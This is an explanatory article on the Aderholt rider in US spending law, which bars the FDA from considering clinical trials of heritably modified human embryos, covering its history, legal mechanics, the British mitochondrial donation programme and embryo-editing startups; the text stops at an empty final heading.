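# The Aderholt rider: how US spending law blocks heritable embryo editing

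## What the rider is and how Congress has kept it in force

The Aderholt rider is a clause in the yearly act that funds the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether researchers may test an unapproved drug or biological product in people. The clause bars the FDA from accepting any proposal for a clinical trial in which a human embryo carries a heritable genetic modification. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the clause effectively bans gene-edited babies while it lasts, even though Congress has passed no standalone law against them. Robert Aderholt, an Alabama Republican, introduced the rider in 2015, and it remains in force in December 2026.

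### What the clause covers, and what kind of law it is

Most gene editing in medicine is not heritable. When doctors edit the blood-forming cells of a patient with sickle cell disease, the change stays in that patient's body and can't pass to their children. Heritable editing, also called germline editing, changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo. The resulting person carries the change throughout their body, including in their eggs or sperm, and can pass it to later generations, along with any editing mistakes. The rider applies only to heritable changes, so it does not stop gene therapy trials in children and adults.

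The rider also covers mitochondrial replacement, a procedure that many people would not call editing. Mitochondria produce energy in cells and carry a small amount of their own DNA. A woman whose mitochondria are defective can pass a severe disease to her children, which the procedure aims to prevent. Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos* describes a version in which a doctor moves the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with defective mitochondria into a donor's egg with healthy ones, then fertilises that egg by IVF. The embryo has DNA from three people. The procedure does not rewrite any genes, but the change is heritable because a girl born from it could pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

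Congress funds most federal agencies one fiscal year at a time, from 1 October to 30 September, through appropriations acts. An appropriations act is an ordinary statute, so an agency that spends money against its terms breaks the law. A condition on a year's money normally ends with the year, and Congress has to enact it again to keep it. Permanent legislation, such as the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA much of its power over clinical trials, stays in force until Congress repeals it. When the chambers miss the October deadline, they usually pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that extends the previous year's funding and its conditions until a set date.

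A rider is a policy provision that members attach to a bill whose main purpose is something else. The Agriculture–FDA appropriations act contains many riders. The fiscal 2016 act, the first to include Aderholt's clause, also allowed a certain fish to be sold as "pollock" and withheld money for inspecting horses before slaughter.

### Enactment in 2015

In April 2015, researchers in China announced that they had edited the genomes of human embryos, the first published experiment to do so. The embryos could not have survived to birth, but the announcement set off an intense debate about whether anyone should make heritable changes to human beings. *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* (Reardon, 2015) reports that the first official response came from the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, which reminded the public that a 1996 law already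 barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos or creates them for study.

The Dickey-Wicker Amendment is also a rider, attached to a different spending bill, and applies only to research the government funds. Before the Aderholt rider, a private clinic or company using its own money would have needed only the FDA's permission to start a trial.

The House of Representatives acted within two months. Its fiscal 2016 bill for the FDA, drafted by a subcommittee that Aderholt chaired, was introduced on 17 June. FDA Law Blog's *Senate and House Lawmakers Add to FDA's To-Do List* reproduces a section forbidding the agency to use its funds to "review or approve" an application for research with heritably modified embryos. The FDA had also commissioned the Institute of Medicine, a body that advises the government on health, to study the ethics of mitochondrial replacement, which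 creates embryos with three genetic parents. The bill would also have required the FDA to set up a committee that included religious experts to review the institute's forthcoming report. The House was therefore considering mitochondrial replacement from the beginning, as well as the Chinese experiment.

Scientists and ethicists held an international summit on human gene editing in Washington in early December 2015. On 18 December, President Obama signed the rider into law as section 749 of the $1.1 trillion Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016. A president cannot strike one section from a bill and sign the rest, and according to Business Insider's *Congress just put a massive roadblock in the way*, refusing to sign risked a government shutdown.

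The same article describes the clause as outlawing federal money for research on modified embryos, which confuses the rider with Dickey-Wicker. Others have since made the same mistake. David Prentice, vice president of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, a research group opposed to abortion, drew the distinction correctly in an op-ed published the day before Obama signed the bill. The institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* summarises his point that Dickey-Wicker already dealt with federal research funding, and that the new language filled a gap by stopping the FDA from even considering a proposal. Prentice called the result a "modest but meaningful protection". He presented it as a pause on genetic experiments with embryos, and stressed that it did not hinder treatments or trials for people already born. He also counted it as the only new pro-life item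 in the funding bill, which suggests that some of its early support came from opponents of abortion.

### The removal and restoration of 2019

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019 and took over drafting its spending bills. Two months earlier, a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, to worldwide condemnation. On 23 May, the Agriculture appropriations subcommittee, now chaired by Sanford Bishop, a Democrat from Georgia, approved a draft bill for fiscal 2020 that left out the rider.

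Bishop had removed the rider himself. He told colleagues that he had been torn about it, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*. *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*, Wagner's account for the Association of American Medical Colleges, reports that Bishop said he wanted to start a discussion of the technology because Congress had not held one while the rider was in the bill.

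Outside pressure to change the clause had come mainly from people interested in mitochondrial replacement. Biopolitical Times' *What Rider?*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, a group critical of heritable modification, identifies them as scientists, patient advocates and bioethicists who wanted affected women to be able to have healthy, genetically related children. Some scientists asked for a narrower clause that would allow mitochondrial replacement but still block the direct editing of embryos. Bishop's draft went further by removing the clause altogether, which would have let the FDA consider applications for both.

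The full Appropriations Committee took up the bill on 4 June, and Aderholt offered an amendment to restore the clause. He argued that the ethics had not caught up with the science, and that editing embryos still involved "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences." Supporters cited the Chinese experiment as an example of what the clause was meant to prevent. Jeff Fortenberry of Nebraska, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, spoke about his daughter, who was born with several heart defects and had come through 12 operations. He credited medical progress for her prospects, but said this progress came from combining innovation with ethics, and that leaving the field to "maverick bioengineers" would risk real harm.

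Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, also cited her family's situation. She carries a variant of the BRCA2 gene that raises the risk of certain cancers, had survived breast cancer, and did not know whether her three children had inherited the variant. She said it was too late for research to keep the variant from them, but it might one day help them avoid passing it on to their own children. She was arguing for heritable editing itself, which the narrower exemption would not have covered.

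The two Democrats with the most power over the bill, Nita Lowey of New York and Bishop, accepted Aderholt's amendment on procedural grounds. Lowey, who chaired the full committee, had disliked the clause since 2015, when it went in without debate. She called it a "blanket denial" that kept the FDA from weighing each application on its merits, and she pointed out that Britain permits mitochondrial replacement under regulation. Bishop also wanted Congress to discuss allowing the procedure. But both held that a question of this size belonged to the authorizing committees, which write the permanent law that agencies operate under, and not to the appropriations committees, which provide money. Bishop had come to see the clause as a safeguard until the authorizing committees acted.

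The committee adopted the amendment by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, so there is no tally of how Democrats divided. Wasserman Schultz was among those who voted no. The committee then approved the whole bill 29 to 21, along party lines. The clause returned in its old form, with no exemption for mitochondrial replacement. Some members probably had not distinguished that technique from embryo editing. Biopolitical Times complained that it was sometimes unclear which one they were talking about.

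### Renewals, and the position in December 2026

In 2016, before the first version expired, the House and the Senate both wrote the clause into their bills for fiscal 2017. At the time of the 2019 vote, Wagner described it as language that had been in the FDA's spending bill since fiscal 2016.

The most recent full-year Agriculture–FDA appropriations act covers fiscal 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025), the president signed it on 12 November 2025 as part of Public Law 119-37. That law gave most agencies only temporary funding but included three full-year appropriations acts, including this one.

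The House's bill for fiscal 2027 is H.R. 8646, the *Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agency Appropriations Act*. The clause is section 734 in the version that the U.S. Congress published when the bill left committee on 1 May 2026. The House passed the bill on 4 June. In their summary, the House Appropriations Committee's *Agriculture, Rural Development, Food and Drug Administration, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, House Republicans listed "retaining the gene editing provision" among the bill's selling points, which implies that the fiscal 2026 act had it as well. The summary also describes the provision as a prohibition on editing heritable genes. This overstates its scope, because the clause covers clinical trials that need the FDA's permission and does not make it unlawful to edit an embryo in a laboratory.

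The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own Agriculture–FDA text on 10 November. The House and Senate still have to agree on a single bill, and if their versions differ on embryos, negotiators will have to choose between them.

In the meantime the FDA is funded by a continuing resolution. The Senate passed it 90 to 6 on 8 August and the House 370 to 48 on 1 September, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports, and the president signed it the next day. It lasts until 11 December 2026, or until a full-year act replaces it. Congress did not need to mention embryos in the resolution, because its first section continues the funding in the fiscal 2026 acts "under the authority and conditions provided in such Acts", and the rider is one of those conditions. The bargaining that delayed the resolution was about other issues. Roll Call's *Senate's funding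 patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026) describes fights over political control of federal grants, money for the Border Patrol and a White House request for new battleships.

The clause has lasted in large part because people who draft a yearly spending bill generally begin with last year's text, change the sums and leave the standing provisions in place. In the fiscal 2027 bill, the clause is section 734, between a section that reserves rural funds for persistently poor counties and one about a rule on growing produce. Keeping it requires no speech or separate vote. To remove it, a chair has to leave it out of the draft or a member has to offer an amendment, and opponents of removal can see either move at once. In 2019, The Hill published an op-ed against the removal six days after the subcommittee's vote, and the clause was back in the bill six days after that.

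Inertia only partly explains that episode. Once Bishop had left the clause out, it would have stayed out unless Aderholt won a vote to restore it. He won that vote in a committee where Democrats had the majority and could have refused him. Leading Democrats who disliked the rider seem to have disliked its sudden removal even more, only about six months after the news from China. One vote is thin evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that by 2019 the clause had become the settled position and members wanted a better reason to drop it than to keep it.

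Anyone who wants the clause removed today faces the same difficulty. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Even with good laboratory results, the company would still need lawmakers willing to remove the clause publicly.

### The argument over making this policy in a spending bill

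The earliest sustained criticism came from I. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, and Eli Adashi, a physician at Brown University, in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* (2016). They argued that a ban open to renewal every year "undermines ongoing conversations" about whether to modify the human germline. Congress had passed the clause during an argument about germline modification, which they accepted was probably a long way off. On their account, the clause's first practical effect was on mitochondrial replacement, a much closer technology, because it disrupted work the FDA already had under way on preventing mitochondrial disease.

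Bishop's 2019 remarks fit the first part of their complaint. Three years after they wrote, Congress had still not held the discussion. It is harder to show that the rider was the cause. Lawmakers avoid many difficult bioethics questions without a rider, and the authorizing committees could have held hearings at any time. At most, perhaps, the rider made the discussion easier to avoid, because nothing would happen while Congress waited.

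*The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) made the best-known case for keeping the rider. Marcy Darnovsky, who directs the Center for Genetics and Society, published the op-ed between the subcommittee's vote and the full committee's. She argued that the rider had brought US policy closer to that of most other countries with developed biotechnology industries. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, she wrote, dozens of national legislatures debated whether to use genetic technology to alter future human beings, and every one passed a law against it.

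This argument defends the ban better than it defends the way Congress made it. An American ban looks less like an accident of budget politics when so many other countries have reached the same answer. But Darnovsky's own history shows that those countries' legislatures debated the question and then wrote laws on it, whereas Congress attached a clause to a bill that had to pass. Her organisation's Biopolitical Times cited her op-ed for the view that burying riders in budget bills is a terrible way to make policy on something this serious. In the same paragraph, it asked Congress to keep this rider "for now" while it found a more open way to decide.

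Critics and defenders of the rider both consider the appropriations process a poor place to settle the matter, as did Lowey and Bishop, who ran that process in the House. The two sides disagree about what should happen until Congress settles it elsewhere. Scientists and ethicists who wanted the rider removed said that this would only let the FDA examine these proposals as it examines any other new treatment, and that the agency could still turn them down. Darnovsky's side objects that an FDA review is mainly about whether a particular trial is safe enough to run, and that a favourable decision could bring heritable modification into American medicine before the public had decided whether it wanted it.

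Bishop's compromise was to keep the clause until the authorizing committees stepped in. Seven years later, the House is still renewing it through the spending bill. In principle, Congress should debate the clause each year when it comes up for renewal, but the 2019 debate took place because Bishop had removed it.

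## How the clause stops a clinical trial

The version of the rider in force is section 734 in the Agriculture–FDA division of Public Law 119-37 (U.S. Congress, *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs, and Extensions*, 2025). Its first sentence forbids the FDA to spend the act's money to "notify a sponsor or otherwise acknowledge receipt of" an application for an exemption to test a drug or biological product in people, if the research involves human embryos "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Under the second, any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", and "the exemption may not go into effect". The U.S. House of Representatives repeated the clause word for word in its fiscal 2027 bill.

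The rider relies on permanent laws that already forbid testing an unapproved product in people without the FDA's permission, and it blocks the only way to get that permission. Its wording does not make it a crime to edit an embryo or to start a pregnancy with an edited one.

### Why an edited embryo needs the FDA's permission

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938), bars new drugs from interstate commerce until the FDA approves them. Approval requires evidence from giving the drug to people, so the act allows an exemption for investigational use. The Public Health Service Act has a matching exemption for biological products, such as vaccines and cell therapies. The sponsor, which is the company, hospital or researcher responsible for the trial, claims the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application (IND). Investigators may not give the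 product to anyone until the IND takes effect. A rule that forbids an activity until a regulator allows it is a premarket gate.

In a letter to John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had made an embryo by mitochondrial replacement, the FDA (2017) explained why it treats a modified embryo as a drug. A clinic that hardly alters human cells or tissues, and meets some other criteria, has to follow only the agency's rules on cells and tissues, which are mainly about preventing infection. Zhang's technique involved "more than minimal manipulation", so in the FDA's view the embryo was also a drug and a biological product, and he needed an IND to use it in patients.

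The FDA had claimed this authority long before the rider existed. *Gene Editing Sperm and Eggs for Use in Clinical Trials* (Macintosh, 2021) cites a 2001 letter in which an FDA director asserted jurisdiction over fertility treatments that transfer genetic material by means other than the union of egg and sperm nuclei. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, also concluded that any clinical use of mitochondrial replacement would require an investigational new drug application (IND).

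The courts have given less guidance. In *Regulating Technology as We Rewrite Nature*, Suter and Cahn (2022) discuss the legal scholar Paul Enríquez's argument for FDA authority, which relies on a 2014 appeals court decision, *United States v. Regenerative Sciences*. That case concerned a stem-cell treatment with no heritable effects, but Enríquez argues that its principles should apply more broadly. He also rejects the objection that germline editing is simply the practice of medicine. Suter and Cahn think FDA regulation is a reasonable approach. But if a court held that an edited embryo was neither a drug nor a biological product, a clinic would not need an IND, and the rider would have no application to block.

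### How the wording closes the 30-day default

Under federal regulations (eCFR), an IND takes effect and the trial can begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency orders a clinical hold, which delays or suspends a trial. The FDA can also let the trial start sooner. It may put an early-stage trial on hold if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the application lacks enough information to judge the risks. To keep a trial from starting, FDA staff must read the application and make such a finding within the 30 days.

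The House's first version of the rider, in June 2015, barred the FDA from using its funds to "review or approve" applications for embryo trials. Under that wording alone, a sponsor could have filed an IND, waited 30 days while the FDA was unable to review it, and claimed that the trial could lawfully begin.

The 30 days run from the date the FDA receives the application, which the agency normally confirms to the sponsor in writing. As enacted, the rider forbids that confirmation and treats the application as never received, so the 30 days never start. Because the exemption "may not go into effect", an FDA official cannot give early permission either.

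The rule that the application counts as never received is essential. On its own, a ban on acknowledging applications might have made it easier for a trial to start by default, because an order putting the trial on hold would acknowledge the application. The rule would also apply even if an official found other money to process the application, so it is more than a spending condition. In *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers specialising in the FDA, also read the clause as both restricting funds and preventing the IND from taking effect.

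The restriction on funds covers only money "made available by this Act", whereas the next section, on produce safety, covers money from "this or any other Act". The difference probably matters little, because the Act also makes available at least some of the fees that companies pay the FDA, and the non-receipt rule applies regardless of where the money comes from.

A company whose trial is on hold gets a written explanation and can correct the problem or ask the FDA to reconsider, but a company that applies to transfer edited embryos gets no decision, so it has nothing to correct or appeal. The FDA has also applied the rider to requests for advice. In April 2016 Zhang asked for a pre-IND meeting, at which a sponsor discusses a planned application with the agency. The FDA declined because of the rider, although the clause does not mention meetings.

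The clause may leave a gap for sponsors who already have an IND in effect. They can add a new study by amendment and start it without a 30-day wait, once they have sent the protocol to the FDA and an ethics board has approved it. FDA's *new drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 3* acknowledges that sponsors can significantly change a study's direction once it has begun. A company with permission for an ordinary gene therapy trial might try to add an embryo study this way. It would have to argue that the amendment was not a submission for an exemption. That argument seems weak, because the amendment would be a request to extend the exemption to new research.

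### Where the penalties come from

The rider contains no penalties, and a sponsor does not commit an offence by filing a forbidden application. But a clinic breaks the permanent drug law if it transfers a modified embryo without an IND in effect. The government can then seek an injunction or prosecute. A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the offender intended to defraud or mislead.

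In Zhang's case the FDA began with an untitled letter (RAPS, 2017), which is milder than a formal warning letter. The agency asked him what he would do to correct the violation and prevent another. It also objected that he had exported the embryo without qualifying for an export exemption. A clinic therefore cannot avoid the drug law simply by making an embryo in the United States and transferring it in another country.

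FDA officials face penalties under a different law, the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend money that Congress has not made available. An official who acknowledged an embryo application would be using paid staff time for a purpose that Congress had refused to fund. Violations can lead to discipline, including dismissal, and knowing and wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to two years in prison. FDA staff therefore have a personal reason to read the rider cautiously, which may help explain why they refused Zhang a meeting.

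### Stopgap funding and shutdowns

A continuing resolution carries the rider forward along with the other conditions in the previous year's act. Congress seems to treat general provisions like the rider as conditions on funding, though one might doubt that a rule about when an application counts as received is one. The stopgap part of Public Law 119-37 lists sections of earlier acts that do not continue, which implies that the others do. The law also cancels a general provision from the fiscal 2024 Agriculture–FDA act that an earlier stopgap had "continued in effect as an authority and condition". Congress would not have needed to cancel that provision if it had already lapsed.

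The fiscal 2025 appropriations and their conditions ran out at the end of September 2025, and Congress passed nothing to replace them until 12 November. Under the usual rule that a condition ends with the year's money, no rider was in force for those six weeks. The gap was longer than the 30 days an IND takes to come into effect. A sponsor whose IND reached the FDA on 1 October could have argued that it took effect on 31 October, because no law then in force treated it as unreceived.

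Congress closed the gap retroactively with Public Law 119-37, which treats the period it covers as having begun on 1 October 2025. The law ratifies spending during the lapse only if that spending was consistent with the new act, so an embryo application from October would now count as never received. The government may not be able to punish a clinic that relied on the 30-day default and transferred an embryo before 12 November, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. No sponsor is known to have tried to use the gap.

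The FDA would still have had its ordinary powers during the lapse. Permanent law required sponsors to have an IND, and agencies may continue work that protects human life during a shutdown, so the FDA could probably have ordered a hold. The lawyer Jennifer Gumer suggests one possible ground in The Hastings Center's *Why Human Germline Editing Might Never Be Legal in the U.S.* She argues the rules on research with children would probably apply to germline editing. These rules allow more than minimal risk only if the research offers the child a direct benefit. Gumer says that no sick child exists before the procedure, and that the parents could usually select a healthy embryo, use donor eggs or sperm, or adopt. On this view, the benefit goes to parents who want a genetically related child.

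The argument depends on what one compares the edited child with. If the same embryo would otherwise develop the disease, a successful edit seems to benefit the child. But a trial would still face serious legal obstacles even if Congress dropped the rider.

### Laboratory research and federal money

A sponsor needs an IND to use a product in people. A privately funded laboratory that edits embryos but never transfers them does not need one, so the rider does not affect its work. Newberger and colleagues note that embryo research may not typically involve an IND. Some states restrict embryo research under their own laws.

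The Dickey-Wicker Amendment, a separate rider in the act that funds the Department of Health and Human Services, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos or exposes them to more than a limited risk of harm. Editing embryos in a laboratory normally involves at least one of these, so researchers have to find other funding.

### The dispute over edited eggs and sperm

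Scientists can also make a heritable change before an embryo exists, by editing eggs, sperm or the stem cells that produce them. Cohen, Sherkow and Adashi (2020) argue in *Gene Editing Sperm and Eggs (not Embryos)* that the rider does not cover this. If they are right, the exception could become important. They expect more researchers to edit eggs and sperm as it becomes possible to grow these cells from stem cells, partly because editing them avoids mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit.

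They argue that the rider concerns changes to a human embryo, and that an egg or a sperm is not an embryo. When a doctor fertilises an edited egg, nobody modifies the resulting embryo. Its genes come from the egg and sperm, much as they would if the parents had chosen a different donor. They add that a sponsor would file the IND before any embryo existed. They also imagine an adult who carries an edited gene and wants to have children. If the rider covered embryos made from edited eggs and sperm, this person would seem to need an IND to reproduce, which Congress is unlikely to have intended.

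Macintosh replied in the same journal that this reading makes the word "created" redundant. Courts try to give effect to every word of a statute, and Congress wrote "created or modified". Her example comes from experiments in which scientists added a gene for a fluorescent protein to cat eggs, fertilised them and produced kittens that glowed green and could pass on the trait. A scientist who did the same with human eggs would be intentionally creating embryos that included a heritable genetic modification. Macintosh also thinks that a Congress worried about heritable changes would want to stop them whether they were made before or after fertilisation. She reads the rider broadly even though she wants Congress to remove it.

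Cohen and his co-authors answered that an embryo does not exist until egg and sperm unite, so the rider can cover only modifications made after that moment. But this strengthens Macintosh's objection. If every modification must come after conception, it is hard to think of a case in which someone creates an embryo to include a modification without also modifying the embryo.

Cohen and colleagues' other arguments also have problems. Every IND describes work that the sponsor has not yet done, so the absence of an embryo on the filing date cannot settle whether the rider applies. An adult with an edited gene would not need an IND to have children in the ordinary way, because no sponsor would be testing a product. Cohen and colleagues also quote the rider without its rule that applications count as never received, and describe it as stopping only two bureaucratic activities, which makes it look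 narrower than it is.

*FDA tells NYC fertility physician to stop marketing 3-parent babies*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes Zhang's technique, which replaces the mitochondria in an egg before fertilisation. The FDA nevertheless told him that his proposal involved "the intentional creation of a genetically modified embryo" and applied the rider.

A court would not have to accept the FDA's view. Cohen and colleagues doubted in 2020 that judges would defer to the agency on an appropriations rider, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the general practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But Congress has kept the wording since the FDA explained its position in 2017, and the members who debated the rider in 2019 understood that it blocked mitochondrial replacement. Macintosh's reading seems more likely to win, though no court has ruled on the question.

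### Four proposals under the clause

Suppose a clinic wants to correct a disease gene in an embryo and transfer the embryo to a woman's uterus. The FDA regards the edited embryo as a drug and a biological product, so the clinic needs an IND. The rider applies because the clinic would be deliberately modifying the embryo and the resulting child could pass on the change. The clinic can send its application, but the 30 days never start. If the clinic transfers the embryo anyway, it breaks the drug law.

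A clinic that wants to use mitochondrial replacement gets the same answer from the FDA. The National Academies describe versions that alter an egg and versions that alter a fertilised egg. FDA's *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* does not distinguish between them and concludes that clinical research "cannot legally proceed in the United States". The rider's wording applies most clearly when the clinic alters a fertilised egg. If the clinic alters the egg before fertilisation, the FDA has to rely on the word "created" in the rider. The clinic might also propose to transfer only male embryos and argue that the change is not heritable because men do not pass on their mitochondria, but the advisory makes no exception for this.

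A clinic that edits the nuclear DNA of an egg, fertilises it and plans a pregnancy still needs an IND, and whether the trial can proceed depends on the dispute over "created". On Macintosh's reading, the rider blocks the application. On Cohen's reading, the FDA must handle it like any other IND, and the trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. The FDA would probably follow the approach it took with Zhang. The clinic could then ask a court to decide, or go ahead and risk prosecution if a court later sided with the FDA.

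A laboratory that edits an embryo and never transfers it needs no IND, so the rider does not apply. Dickey-Wicker will usually prevent the laboratory from using federal research money, and any state restrictions still apply. If the laboratory later decides to transfer one of the embryos, it will need an IND, and the rider will block the application.

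## What the rider has prevented and what has moved abroad

The rider closes the only lawful route to a US trial, but it has prevented a trial only if somebody would otherwise have run one. It seems likely that somebody would have tested mitochondrial replacement, because a British clinic treated patients under licence during years when the FDA could not consider an application. A trial of embryo editing is much more doubtful, because nobody yet knows how to edit embryos safely.

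### Mitochondrial replacement in the United States

In February 2016, about seven weeks after Obama signed the rider, the Institute of Medicine delivered the ethics study the FDA had commissioned. The institute concluded that cautious trials of mitochondrial replacement could be ethical under certain conditions. It recommended that researchers begin with women at risk of passing on a severe disease and at first transfer only male embryos, because men do not pass their mitochondria to their children. It said the FDA could consider female embryos once it had evidence from the boys born in those trials.

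The FDA had asked whether trials could be ethical and was told that they could, under certain conditions. Because of the rider, it could not act on this advice, and two months later it refused to meet with John Zhang, a doctor who was planning a trial. Even without the rider, a trial might not have started. FDA staff would still have had to judge the laboratory and animal evidence, and they might have put a first application on hold.

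Zhang used Mexico to avoid the ordinary requirement to get the FDA's permission, not because of the rider. His patient, a Jordanian woman, had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, a fatal neurological disease. His team made the embryo in New York and sent it to Mexico for transfer. The boy was born in April 2016, so the transfer must have taken place in 2015, months before the rider became law.

When the FDA wrote to Zhang in August 2017 to object to his marketing of the technique, the rider left him no lawful way to offer it in the United States. Without the rider, the agency could have told him to apply for permission.

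### The British programme

Britain changed its fertility law to permit the procedure, which doctors there call mitochondrial donation, and the National Health Service opened a clinical programme in Newcastle in 2017. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the fertility regulator, licenses the clinic and the practitioners and decides on each patient separately. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the authority had approved all 32 applications it had decided, and that four more were pending.

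The Newcastle team uses a version called pronuclear transfer. Embryologists fertilise the patient's egg and a donor's egg. About 8 to 13 hours later, they remove the nuclear DNA from both eggs and place the parents' DNA, taken from the patient's egg, in the donor's.

*Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for the 32 approved women. Of these, 25 had eggs collected and 22 had them fertilised. Eight became pregnant. At the time of the report, seven had given birth to eight children, including identical twins, and the other was still pregnant.

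Some of the mother's mitochondria always travel with the nuclear DNA. In five of the eight babies, the standard blood test found none of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA, which means it made up less than about 3% of the total. The other three had 5%, 12% and 16%. Doctors associate levels above 60% with a higher risk of symptoms, so all eight babies seem to be well below the risky range.

All the children were healthy at birth and are developing normally. The oldest is five. One had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which doctors treated successfully. Another had a mild form of infant epilepsy that stopped by itself. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure contributed to either problem. IVF carries a somewhat higher risk of heart defects, and the mother of the child with high blood fats had extremely high blood fats herself during pregnancy.

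The main open question is whether the mother's mitochondria can multiply after the transfer. In about a fifth of the stem cell lines grown from such embryos, her mitochondrial DNA completely replaced the donor's. Hyslop and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors used a related technique to treat infertility, and in one of the six babies, 40% to 60% of the mitochondrial DNA came from the mother. The levels in the babies with 12% and 16% probably rose later too, because the team found no more than 3.9% in any of the 62 embryos it tested, which were unsuitable for treatment. British rules do not let the clinic test the embryos it transfers for carried-over DNA.

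It is also too early to say how much disease the programme has prevented. Five of the eight women who became pregnant carried mutations for a form of inherited blindness that usually begins in early adulthood, and many carriers never develop it. In the transfer group, seven patients carried one of the two most common mutations that affect several organs, and none of them became pregnant. Mutation levels in blood and urine samples may not reflect those in the heart or brain. Hyslop and colleagues call the procedure a way to reduce risk and say doctors must keep following the children.

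### The cost to American families

The rider does not affect every woman with a mitochondrial disease. Many have a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondrial DNA, and a US clinic can legally test their embryos and transfer one with a low level of the faulty kind. In the British series, 39 women had embryo testing, and they had 18 children.

The rider harms women whose mitochondrial DNA is all or nearly all faulty. Hyslop and colleagues examined fertilised eggs from ten women who had a mixture of healthy and faulty mitochondrial DNA but chose pronuclear transfer. Seven of the women had no fertilised eggs with less than 30% faulty DNA, the clinic's usual limit. Such women can use a donor's egg, adopt, take the risk or have no children, but in the United States they cannot use mitochondrial replacement to try for a healthy child who is genetically theirs. Two of the women who became pregnant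 in Newcastle came from families in which the disease had already killed a child.

The United States has about five times Britain's population, so a rough guess is that an American programme that began at the same time as Britain's and did equally well for its size would have produced about 40 births by 2025. The number might well have been lower, because the FDA could have taken years to approve a trial, a rule allowing only male embryos would have excluded about half of those available, and American patients might have had to pay for treatment that the National Health Service provides. American women cannot easily use the British programme, which accepts only women who live in the UK.

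These American families have also avoided a risk, because if the mother's mitochondria often recover, some of their children would have been born with the disease they were trying to prevent. Americans can now learn from the British children before deciding, although a woman who was 38 in 2016 has probably lost her chance.

### The companies that want to edit embryos

Editing the nuclear DNA of embryos attracted little commercial interest until several companies appeared in 2025. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* quotes Aleksei Mikhalchenko, a biologist who has edited embryos in the laboratory, as saying that in the six years before then he had seen no sign that anyone wanted to take the work to the clinic.

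Preventive, in San Francisco, has the most money, with almost $30 million in private funding announced by its founder, the gene-editing scientist Lucas Harrington. KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, among the reported backers. Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, has also invested. A news item republished by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the sum as the largest known investment in heritable editing. Preventive says it aims to find out whether the newest tools can safely correct serious genetic diseases.

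Katherine Long, a Wall Street Journal reporter who investigated the company, said in KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that it was exploring work in other jurisdictions, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. She also reported that executives had privately mentioned a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. Harrington called that inaccurate and said the company would not try to produce a baby until its research showed the technique was safe.

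Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded Manhattan Genomics in New York in 2025, originally as the Manhattan Project. Hysolli had led biological sciences at Colossal Biosciences, a company trying to bring back extinct animals. NPR (2025) reported that at its launch Manhattan Genomics did not disclose its investors or how much it had raised. The company campaigned to change both the rider and Dickey-Wicker, and closed in March 2026 after a dispute between the founders.

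Tie then started Origin Genomics, which said it would work only in the United States. The company was still testing its technology on cells in September, when *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) profiled it. Tie also wants to offer mitochondrial replacement. *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, a hostile account from the Center for Genetics and Society, reports that she hopes to get around the federal restrictions through state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments. This plan looks weak because such laws generally cover only treatments that have completed an initial human trial, which the rider prevents, and because a state cannot waive federal drug law.

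Bootstrap Bio, in California, is the most open about wanting to do more than prevent disease. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that the company was raising money to develop embryo editing, either to eliminate inherited disease or to enhance desirable traits. Its co-founder Chase Denecke has suggested that it might run trials in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras. But Undark describes those as trials of gene editing in adults, which the rider does not restrict. If Bootstrap runs them in Honduras, it will be to avoid the FDA's ordinary requirements.

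Only Preventive's reported interest in the Emirates looks like a response to the ban on embryo trials, and that is just a possibility the company has explored. None of these companies is known to have transferred an edited embryo in any country.

### What the 2026 Columbia study found

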